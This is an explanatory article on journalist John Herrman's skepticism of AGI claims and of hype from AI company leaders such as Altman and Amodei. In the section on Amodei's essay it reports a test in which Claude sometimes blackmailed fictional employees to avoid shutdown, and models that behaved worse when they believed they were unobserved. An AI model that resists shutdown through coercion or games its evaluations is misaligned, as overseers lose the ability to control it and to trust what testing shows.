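# John Herrman's skepticism of AGI claims and AI company hype

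## Who John Herrman is and which claims he examines

John Herrman is an American journalist who writes about technology for *New York* magazine and its news site, Intelligencer. Several of his columns cover artificial intelligence companies, particularly their executives' predictions that machines will match human abilities within a few years, transform society, and perhaps end humanity. Herrman asks what such claims do for the companies that make them. In his 2024 and 2026 columns on the subject, he does not argue that machines with human-level abilities are impossible.

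### Career and method

New York Magazine (2022) announced in August that it had hired John Herrman as a contributing editor and technology columnist to cover the tech industry, digital culture and how they change people and society. He came from the *New York Times*, which had hired him in 2016 as one of its first three David Carr fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants, and assigned him to the business and media desks (Poynter, 2016). Before joining the *Times*, he co-edited The Awl, a small website about culture and media, and ran BuzzFeed's technology section, having started out at Gizmodo and *Popular Mechanics* (Roush, 2022).

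His subjects there were mostly large platforms and the odd behavior that develops around them. He wrote about Twitter's ambitions, the surveillance that came with Amazon's Ring doorbells and, in *All Your Favorite Brands, From BSTOEM to ZGGCD* (2020), the pseudo-brands that sell through Amazon. In May 2024, according to *John Herrman*, a page about his appearances on the New York public radio station WNYC, he argued on air that TikTok owed its rise less to an all-powerful algorithm than to its users' willingness to engage. He typically looks to people's behavior to explain what others attribute to the power of technology.

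His magazine column, "Screen Time", is opinion and analysis. He writes about what executives publish, what their employees post, how enthusiasts react and what investors pay. He does not run benchmarks (standard tests of what an AI model can do) or judge how a model works inside. In his Intelligencer column *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), he told readers to keep in mind, when reading anything Dario Amodei says, that Amodei leads a for-profit AI developer, Anthropic, with a reported value of around $350 billion. His skepticism is compatible with rapid improvement in the products. In the same column, he accepted as fact that updates to the major models had suddenly made them much better at writing software, and he called Amodei's thinking on AI development provocative and interesting.

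Herrman made the same distinction in *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, his 2024 Intelligencer column about AI enthusiasts who fell for an anonymous account's strawberry-themed promises. He set aside whether human-level AI is plausible or inevitable and took up the separate question of whether companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were about to release anything that matched their "oracular messaging". He answered by discussing what the messaging did for OpenAI.

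Knowing who profits from a prediction helps a reader decide how hard to look for other evidence, and perhaps how much to discount the prediction when there is none, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true. A drug company gains from announcing that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. To judge whether a prediction is true, a reader has to know what it means, and the AI industry's vocabulary makes that difficult.

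### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster isn't AGI, because it can't help with other tasks, such as preparing a tax return.

Herrman is a careful writer, but his definition of AGI differs between two versions of his 2024 column. The web version told Intelligencer readers that AGI was a term for "humanlike abilities in AI", while the print version, *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (2024), described the abilities as human or superhuman. The difference hardly matters in a column about online culture, but it matters a great deal in a forecast, because a system that does what an ordinary office worker does and a system that outthinks every scientist alive would arrive at different times (if both arrive) and would affect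 the world very differently.

Superintelligence is the usual word for the more extreme case, AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book of that name. Many people in the field expect AGI to lead to superintelligence fairly quickly, because a machine that can do everything a human researcher does can also do AI research and help build its successor. The "singularity", which also appears in Herrman's columns, is the theoretical point at which this self-improvement escapes human control. As the terms are ordinarily understood, an executive who promises superintelligence by some year is also promising AGI by then.

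Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never again decide what happens to them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, warned of such a future, "an irreversible loss of human control", in an October 2023 position paper quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*. People who think these outcomes are likely are often called "doomers", usually by those who disagree with them.

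### Why OpenAI's definition is hard to test

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This looks more precise than "humanlike abilities" because it ties the idea to work, which people can observe and which has a price.

The charter's definition leaves several choices to anyone who tries to apply it, though. "Most" could be counted in occupations, tasks, hours or wages, and the totals would differ. "Outperform" could mean doing better than the average worker, the best specialist or a well-run team, and it is unclear how to judge a system that is much cheaper than a person but slightly worse. "Economically valuable work" presumably includes plumbing, nursing and unloading trucks, yet much of the talk about AGI concerns work that can be done at a computer.

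A system could beat professionals at nearly all desk work and still be unable to lift a box. An observer who measures work by wages might find that desk work makes up more than half of the total and conclude that AGI has arrived, while one who counts hours worked across the world might find that physical labor dominates and conclude that it has not. Both would be applying the charter faithfully. Automation also changes prices. Once a machine does a task for almost nothing, the task may no longer count as economically valuable, and the machine then has to outperform people at most of the work that remains.

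OpenAI's charter is vague about the threshold for AGI, which makes a claim that AGI is near hard to check. A defender of the charter could fairly reply that many useful terms are imprecise, that OpenAI wrote the document to set out its duties rather than to make forecasts, and that no AI system of 2018 came close to meeting its definition. But a prediction that outsiders could check would name a set of tasks, a group of people to compare against, a pass mark, a date and a grader other than the company. "AGI soon" specifies none of these. If the expected time passes, the forecaster can say that AGI has already arrived or that critics misunderstood what it was.

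The meaning of AGI has drifted in public statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2024 that AGI would probably come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, compared this with OpenAI's statement almost two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity" and give everyone incredible new capabilities. Altman may have changed his mind about how societies absorb technology. But an AGI that matters little is easier to build than one that elevates humanity, and a listener who remembers only that "AGI is coming" can't tell which one is meant.

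### AGI and superintelligence are near

Herrman has jokingly called Amodei an "AI essayist" and Altman an "AI blogger". Many of these claims do appear in long personal essays that executives post, which circulate as news.

In September 2024, Altman published an essay called "The Intelligence Age", in which he wrote that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days". The phrase appeared in the headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Counting in days makes the event sound close, but "a few thousand" could mean two thousand days (early 2030), three thousand (late 2032) or five thousand (mid-2038). Altman also wrote that it might take longer. His caution was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but it also means that his prediction has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

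Altman's terms also varied. The technology writer M.G. Siegler observed that "The Intelligence Age" did not use the term "AGI" and referred instead to superintelligence, the step beyond it, while a later and fairly similar Altman post went back to AGI. In January 2025, Altman wrote in another post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The claim depends heavily on that qualifier, which does not specify which understanding he had in mind.

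Altman's boldest version of this claim came in June 2025, in "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff, the period in which AI progress feeds on itself, had started, and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. But he also made forecasts that can be checked, including that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find novel insights.

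Other writers have also asked what such an essay is for. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter writer who wants faster growth and technical progress called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the piece as a serious attempt both to inform and to persuade. In *Thanks For the Memos*, a blogger who fears the future Altman describes thanked him for sharing his thoughts, then accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, in the blogger's view, by default it would not.

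Altman's belief in superintelligence seems to predate OpenAI, which complicates a purely commercial reading of his claims, whatever the company has since gained from them. In February 2015, some ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to promote at the time.

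### Society is about to change

Amodei's best-known contribution is "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay. He avoids the term AGI there, which he considers imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype, and writes instead of "powerful AI". His description is much more specific than OpenAI's charter. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run in millions of copies, which together would make up a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Some parts of the description can be checked, such as whether a system has proved an unsolved theorem.

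Amodei also made enormous claims about how powerful AI would change society. He expected it to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and he described the defeat of most diseases, billions of people leaving poverty, and a renaissance of liberal democracy. He said these outcomes assumed that everything goes right. That condition is honest, but it also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because any disappointment can count as something that went wrong. The medical claim is the most specific because it gives a rate of progress.

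Readers have disagreed about the essay's mood. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* presents it as an optimistic blueprint for curing disease and ending poverty. Herrman, in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse*, also noted the optimism but called the essay "haunted by threats" and said Amodei wrote it partly to answer people who took him for a doomer. Amodei explained in the essay that he had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He followed it in January 2026 with "The Adolescence of Technology", which Fortune (2026) described as a 20,000-word warning.

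### AI could end humanity

One of the industry's famous claims is a single sentence. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it, so the leaders of three of the foremost AI labs had endorsed the idea that their own field might cause human extinction.

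The sentence was short enough that people could sign it who would have argued over a longer text. They did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, when or how it might happen, or what any government should do about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign in good conscience alongside someone who puts it at one in two. The sentence is therefore nearly impossible to refute, but it commits its signatories to very little and did not oblige any lab to slow down.

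It is unusual for a manufacturer to warn that its product may be powerful enough to end the species, and the warning invites the question Herrman asks about all such claims. That question applies much less to some of the other signatories. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton, as Fortune (2026) recounted, had left Google that same month specifically to speak freely about the risk.

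## AGI predictions and what companies gain from them

In *New York*'s September 9–22, 2024 issue, Herrman asked what OpenAI gains from AGI predictions. His column was about the enthusiasts who gather on X, Discord and Reddit to guess what the company will release next.

### The strawberry account and Lily Ashwood

In early August 2024, an anonymous X user promised followers that they were "about to taste agi", with a strawberry emoji. The user also wrote that the singularity had already arrived and "Tonight, we evolve." The emoji was a hint for people who knew the rumor that OpenAI was developing a "reasoning" technology code-named Strawberry. Altman had posted a photo of strawberries minutes earlier.

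The poster's many specific predictions caught the attention of AI influencers, some of whom wondered whether an unreleased OpenAI model was writing the posts. Then Altman replied to the account, unprompted. Herrman, writing in Intelligencer, described the scenario as plainly absurd, down to the account's profile picture of the hero of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant. But Altman was the one person sure to know the truth, so his reply made the idea plausible to the most receptive enthusiasts.

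The promised release dates passed without a release. Reddit's r/singularity community banned mentions of the account. Marie Haynes, a search-optimization specialist with some following among AI fans, admitted in a blog post that she had been duped. She still concluded that her alarm was justified because people weren't prepared for what was coming.

Meanwhile, a woman called Lily Ashwood had begun appearing in live voice chats on X about the supposedly imminent release of GPT-5. She answered a wide range of questions fluently but was cagey about some subjects, and some listeners decided that she was the new model. They questioned her the way they would prompt a chatbot and came away unsure. The strawberry poster egged them on, and they began collecting evidence: "suspicious noise-gating" in her audio, a recent paper OpenAI researchers had co-signed about proving who is a real person online,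 and the letters I-L-Y-A in the middle of her name, which matched the first name of Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had left after clashing with Altman. Ashwood, who said she was a single mother from Massachusetts, posted a video making light of the affair, which some observers took as further proof that she was a machine.

People who knew the technology well were fooled too. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous figure famous for getting AI tools to break their makers' rules, briefly thought Ashwood might be AI and later held a debriefing with his followers, some of whom were angry with him. Herrman was not especially scornful about this. He thought it fairly uncontroversial that machines that talk like people might fool people, and reasonable to worry that products such as ChatGPT exploit users' willingness to treat them as persons. In this case, however, people who had been waiting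 for a humanlike machine were fooled by one another rather than by a machine.

### Herrman's argument about OpenAI

Herrman wrote that OpenAI combined broad claims that human-level intelligence was imminent with cryptic posts by employees, some of them minor celebrities among AI fans, and secrecy about its actual product plans. He judged that this had built up anticipation "in ways that materially benefit OpenAI". He named investors as the audience, who were growing more skeptical in 2024 and needed to hear that much bigger models were coming, with GPT-4 already getting old. He called whether the technology would match the talk "another matter entirely".

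The August episode suggests why the practices work better together. OpenAI had published no release schedule that outsiders could check rumors against, so they could mistake a stranger with a strawberry emoji for a leaker and a reply from Altman for confirmation. When the rumored dates turned out to be wrong, OpenAI had nothing to retract.

Herrman documents the anticipation but only infers that companies benefit from it. He quotes no investor, and a frenzy on Reddit doesn't show that anyone invested because of it. OpenAI did raise $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, a few weeks after the column. That fits his account, but investors may instead have been persuaded by ChatGPT's enormous audience and growing revenue. Secrecy also has an ordinary explanation, since most technology companies hide their plans from competitors. And Herrman reported that some OpenAI employees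 had posted calls for people to calm down, which would be odd in a coordinated campaign. His argument doesn't require such a campaign, though, because hype can benefit a company even if nobody there planned it.

### Money, staff and standing

Later reporting supports Herrman's point about money. In *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) wrote that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off".

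OpenAI also had a more direct financial interest in the term. Max Read, a journalist and tech critic, pointed out in a 2025 *Columbia Journalism Review* Q&A that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft allowed it to end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI's right to leave thus depended on a term with no agreed meaning. In October 2025 the two companies announced that a panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration. The AI news site The Decoder noted that they had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. It added that leaders at both companies had recently dismissed AGI in public as a "pointless" or "nonsensical" term.

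AGI predictions may also help a company hire. An engineer with several offers might well prefer the employer who claims to be building the most important machine in history. Herrman doesn't make this argument in the 2024 column, where OpenAI's employees appear as a source of hype rather than as people attracted by it. He also doesn't discuss there how the predictions affect a company's standing with journalists and officials.

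In early 2025, several prominent journalists told their audiences to take AGI seriously. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* reported that "person after person" from AI labs and government had been telling him it was about to happen, and his colleague Kevin Roose warned that most people were underestimating it. Read objected that the term was vague. He also thought that talk of AGI's arrival misleads readers into imagining a single moment, like Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, when companies have in fact been building and spreading AI gradually for some time. He said that journalists who announce that AGI is coming help AI companies raise money, and that "You become part of the industry when you do that."

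Read thought that elite opinion mattered more for AI than it had for earlier internet products. Facebook's success depended on whether ordinary people signed up, but he thought a small number of bosses, politicians and investors would decide whether AI replaces workers, and that journalists still had some influence over them.

Herrman and Read agree about who profits from AGI predictions but focus on different groups that spread them. In Herrman's column, a company and its fans produce the hype together, and the press hardly appears. Read is concerned with reporters who, in good faith, lend a company's forecast the authority of their newspapers. He also wants journalists to stop using the term AGI, whereas Herrman defines it and keeps using it. Like Herrman, Read accepts that the technology may be powerful. He said that a reporter could drop the term without claiming that AI doesn't work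 or will never make money, and he liked the comparison of large language models to the printing press.

A journalist in Klein's position could reasonably answer that when many well-placed people expect something enormous within two or three years, their expectation is news. Klein's guest, Ben Buchanan, had advised the Biden administration on AI and was not speaking for a lab. But the strength of this answer depends on how independent the sources are. Officials presumably learn much of what they know about unreleased systems from the labs, so ten worried sources may amount to two or three independent ones. A reporter could check by asking each source what they have personally seen a system do.

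Critics have interests too, and Read was open about his. Vox Media, the owner of *New York*, had a deal to license its articles to OpenAI. When Read wrote for the magazine, he asked to have his work excluded, and the company's lawyers told him he could not. He therefore had a grievance, as well as a writer's ordinary reasons to hope that machines won't replace writers. *New York* also publishes Herrman, so OpenAI was paying the company that owns his magazine. Most people who comment on AI have some financial connection to it, so that alone is not enough reason to dismiss what they say.

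### Motive and truth

A company's prediction is weaker evidence if the company has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener thinks a prediction has a 20% chance of being true, and that the company would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the company make it should raise the listener's estimate only to about 22%, because the company would probably have made it anyway. Suppose instead that false predictions hurt the company, so it would make this one only 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should then raise the estimate to about 69%.

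The listener does not end up below 20% in either case, so a company's interest in a claim is not evidence for the opposite claim. Some of the independent evidence was unfavorable to the companies when Barfield wrote in March 2025. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey covered only one route to AGI, and opinions from early 2025 are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

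People who stand to gain from a forecast may still sincerely believe it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that the gulf between academics and industry might come from career choices, because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If so, agreement among a lab's employees is weaker evidence than it looks, since doubters tended not to apply.

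Labs also know things that the public doesn't. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on politics and technology, contrasted a mid-career manager who uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails, and doesn't understand the hype, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends all day watching AI exceed the most optimistic benchmarks and doesn't think it is hype. Lab employees use unreleased models weeks before anyone else and see early training data on later models months ahead, so they are often describing progress that neither the public nor the government can see. If Axios is right, a critic like Herrman, who compares what executives publish with what their companies have released, is always judging the claims against slightly old technology.

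Early access to models helps the labs more with short-term forecasts than long-term ones. Someone who has used next month's model is well placed to predict next month, and early training data may help them predict a season or two further. Neither helps much in predicting whether superintelligence will arrive in a few thousand days, so insiders are extrapolating like everyone else, though from somewhat more recent information. Outsiders still can't check the labs' claims, because a lab that has seen something astonishing could publish the same essay as one that only wants investors to think it has. The strawberry poster, who had seen nothing, exploited the same uncertainty.

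### A forecast in a securities filing

Anthropic made a prediction of this kind in November 2026, though the example is not Herrman's. It appeared in the registration statement, known as an S-1, that US law required the company to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it could sell shares to the public for the first time. A false statement in an S-1 can be costly.

The prediction concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve at twice the baseline rate, or be expected to. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater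 acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic changed its account twice in about two weeks. In its original filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

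Zinner explained that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a safety decision that waits for benchmarks may come too late. That is a good reason to count expectations, but the same rule allows a company to declare a milestone based on models that outsiders have never seen.

A company that puts the claim in a registration statement takes on much more legal risk than an executive who posts it in an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Congress has since given companies some protection for forecasts, but not in initial public offerings. Still, a company isn't liable just because its forecast fails. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion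 doesn't become a false statement of fact by turning out to be mistaken, although a company can mislead investors by leaving out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The SEC doesn't vouch for what companies file, either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy.

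By the earlier arithmetic, the filing deserves more weight than a blog post, mainly as evidence that Anthropic believes what it wrote. It is weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

Anthropic had money at stake. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares and their price blank. By November 17, a week after declaring the threshold met, the company had filled in 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final price was $83, according to a CNBC report relayed in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, enough to raise about $68.5 billion. Anthropic itself was selling about 801 million of the shares, so each extra dollar per share was worth about $800 million to it before fees. None of this shows that the threshold statement raised the price, or that Anthropic timed it to do so. A company has to update its prospectus when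 something important changes during an offering.

The statement could appeal to investors all the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the original filing, identified the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. An acceleration that the safety policy treats as dangerous is also, for a shareholder, a sign that the plan is working. (Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly.)

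Other details don't look much like hype. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic made the unflattering admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration, and it also warned in the filing that it might lose track of parts of its own research as AI took over more of the work. It saved its grander language for the video it showed prospective investors, in which Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles".

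Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR, an independent evaluator that had seen internal data, listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. That may well be true, but it left investors to buy the shares without the evidence they needed to judge the forecast.

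## Warnings of catastrophe from AI company leaders

A company that promises superintelligence gives investors a reason to buy its shares, but it is less obvious what the company gains by warning that the same technology could kill millions of people. Herrman discussed one of the longest of these warnings, Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", in his February 2, 2026 column, *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse*.

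### The risks and remedies in Amodei's essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027 and can act ten times as fast as everyone else. He then described what a national security adviser should fear about it. He thought such AI systems had a decent chance of arriving within one or two years, and a very strong chance within the next few.

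Amodei began with the possibility that the systems act on goals of their own. He disagreed both with people who think this can't happen, because companies train models to follow instructions, and with people who think it must, because power helps with almost any goal. He wrote that training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and that some of the strange behaviors that result could be persistent and destructive. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers told the company's model, Claude, that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Other companies' models often did the same. Testing before release may not catch such problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some tests as tests, and when researchers altered one model internally to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse.

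Amodei also feared terrorists, and biological weapons most of all. Few people now have both the skill and the desire to make a plague, but an AI that guides a novice through months of laboratory work would change that. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company added filters that block dangerous answers and account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei also supported mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He admitted that most violent loners may lack the patience for such a project, but he didn't want to rely on that.

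He worried even more about governments and other large organizations that might use AI to seize power through drone armies, total surveillance and personalized propaganda. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers and AI companies themselves, though he said including the companies was somewhat awkward. He wanted the United States to stop selling China chips and chipmaking tools, and he wanted strict limits on how democracies use AI at home.

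The rest of the essay covers mass unemployment, extreme concentrations of wealth, and side effects of rapid change, such as AI-invented religions or a general loss of purpose. Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because others would carry on. But he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

### Confident forecasts, hesitant proposals

Herrman thought Amodei's essay argued persuasively about AI development and safety, from what he called "a tall set of wild premises". He was much less impressed by its politics. Amodei describes technical progress in terms of what AI will do and can do, Herrman wrote, but his calls to action are "a string of half-convinced shoulds and maybes". Herrman found the essay an extremely grim preview of how American politics might respond to AI.

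The chapter on the economy supports Herrman's view. Amodei wrote that in the end "AI will be able to do everything". To address a change of that size, he proposed better data on job losses, steering business customers toward doing more with the same staff, paying employees after they stop being useful, philanthropy, and progressive taxation. He did not specify a tax rate or say whether the tax should apply to everyone or to AI companies in particular. He described all of these measures as ways to buy time.

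Elsewhere the contrast is weaker. Amodei was firm about chips, and he named two state laws that Anthropic had supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. His forecasts also carry many qualifications, as Herrman acknowledged. Amodei also had a reason for going slowly on regulation, since rules written before anyone understands a danger tend to miss it and burden people who doubt the danger and might be right.

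Not all readers who share Amodei's fears accepted that reason. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, faults him for caricaturing people more worried than he is and for not making stronger calls to action. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay to *Fortune*'s readers more for its remedies than its warnings. Herrman and the LessWrong critic both found the proposals inadequate. The critic thought they fell short of the danger, while Herrman thought they were unsuited to the world in which someone would have to enact them.

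A passage in jmason.ie's *Dario Amodei’s Warnings About AI Are About Politics, Too* (2026) appears to come from the same column, under a different headline. The writer says that without the AI, Amodei's essay would read like a social-democratic election platform, and that much of it concerns problems "we" should have dealt with long ago, such as inequality and surveillance. He credits Amodei with being more honest than industry peers who vaguely mention a universal basic income. He suggests the fear in the essay is mostly about "the way things already are" and where they have been heading for years, rather than about engineered organisms or an AI takeover.

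That describes the pages on wealth well. Amodei pointed out there that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US economic output, and that Elon Musk, at roughly $700 billion, had already passed the modern equivalent before most of AI's economic impact had arrived. The description doesn't fit the pages on biology, because Amodei's worry there is about what a novice can learn from a model, and it would be the same in a country with no billionaires.

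By early 2026, Herrman wrote, American politics had forced the AI labs into partisan camps, but he saw them doing much the same things. They spent as much money as they could raise, raced one another openly, and donated to whichever politicians they needed. Amodei and perhaps Hassabis counted as liberals, Musk and perhaps Mark Zuckerberg counted as pro-Trump accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible), and Altman took whichever side the occasion required. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described Amodei as one of a group of "committed leftists" and "doomers".

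Amodei answers that a careful company has to stay at the front because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. But every lab can say the same about its rivals, and a lab that believed none of the warnings would behave in much the same way. An outsider therefore can't tell from the racing alone which companies believe the warnings.

### The forecast about entry-level jobs

Amodei's most famous warning is about job losses, not extinction. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%.

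He defended the forecast at length in the essay. Machines have displaced workers before, he wrote, and people who left farms found jobs in factories. He expected AI to be different because it is improving much faster than earlier machines did and covers most kinds of mental work at once. A graduate who can't find a job in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI threatens all three. AI companies also quickly find their models' weaknesses and train the next models to overcome them, so the gaps people used to fill may not last. He granted that many businesses would adopt the technology slowly, which he said was why he had allowed up to five years.

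The forecast has dates, which makes it easier to check than "a few thousand days", but Amodei has not described the outcome consistently. In the main text of the essay, he recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs. In a footnote, he wrote that it would "disrupt" them. A junior accountant whose job is disrupted could remain employed but spend her day checking an AI's work.

Amodei's warning that software will soon do the work of junior staff is the one that comes closest to an advertisement, because it suggests to employers that buying the software might cut their payroll. A warning about a plague gives customers no such reason to buy. But the warning about jobs could also hurt the industry, since it frightens voters and strengthens the case for the taxes on AI companies that Amodei himself raised as a possibility.

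### The claim that warnings are marketing

Several critics go well beyond Herrman and say that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to sell themselves. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, calls this "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers existed. He had in mind an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they are morally obliged to stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

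Amodei defends a third possibility. A company could sincerely believe that the danger is real, that its own withdrawal would barely delay it, and that having a careful developer at the front makes things somewhat safer. Newport plainly finds this position convenient, and it is. It also rests on claims that could be false, since a leading lab that shut down might slow the field considerably or frighten governments into acting. But a company that is wrong about this is making a terrible mistake in good faith. Its warnings would be marketing only in the cynical half of Newport's dilemma, where the company is inventing the danger.

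Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of following a routine of "Scare, hype, release" with its Mythos model. He traced the routine to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. Amodei worked at OpenAI then and co-wrote the announcement. OpenAI released the full model within the year. The pattern is real, but a developer that was honestly worried, took precautions and then released the model would leave the same record. Telling the two apart would require looking at what the developer did between the warning and the release.

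Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, has focused on Anthropic's reputation. In June 2026, on WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, he discussed how the company had established itself as the ethical AI developer, even gaining a place at the Pope's presentation of his encyclical on AI. The image seemed to be helping the company, whose valuation had risen from around $350 billion at the time of Herrman's column to nearly $1 trillion. In his essay, Amodei had cited an earlier rise in the valuation to argue that honesty had not hurt Anthropic. People had told him that criticizing government policy would harm the company, he wrote, but its valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it did so. Merchant could cite the same growth as evidence that honesty had helped, but neither man can separate the effect of the company's reputation from the effect of its sales.

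Other critics think the companies want control. Jarvis (2026) wrote in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* that the real doomers are people in the industry who say their technology could doom humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control over it". But Amodei wrote that AI companies need a great deal of scrutiny and that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate. The disclosure laws he backed exempt smaller companies, so they burden Anthropic but not its would-be challengers, the reverse of what an incumbent seeking protection would want. The suspicion is more plausible for his policy of keeping chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors whether or not it helped democracy.

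A climate reporter at The New Republic found Amodei's warnings "eerily familiar". The reporter recalled that oil companies had backed efforts to play down global warming for years, then began to sound like climate scientists once policymakers seemed to be taking the problem seriously. The comparison shows that a company can adopt its critics' language without changing its business. The order of events was different in AI, however, because Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

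Critics can also reinforce the hype unintentionally. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerations and then condemns them, and the writer Cory Doctorow has often applied the term to AI. For example, a journalist who denounces a lab for building a machine that could enslave humanity also implies that the lab can build one.

Herrman's position is narrower than any of these. He noted that Anthropic goes to great lengths to publicize its efforts to reduce risk, and he told readers to remember Amodei's financial interest. He did not say that Amodei was pretending or the dangers were imaginary. His criticism of the labs' conduct would stand even if every executive's fear were sincere.

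### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned with a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry.

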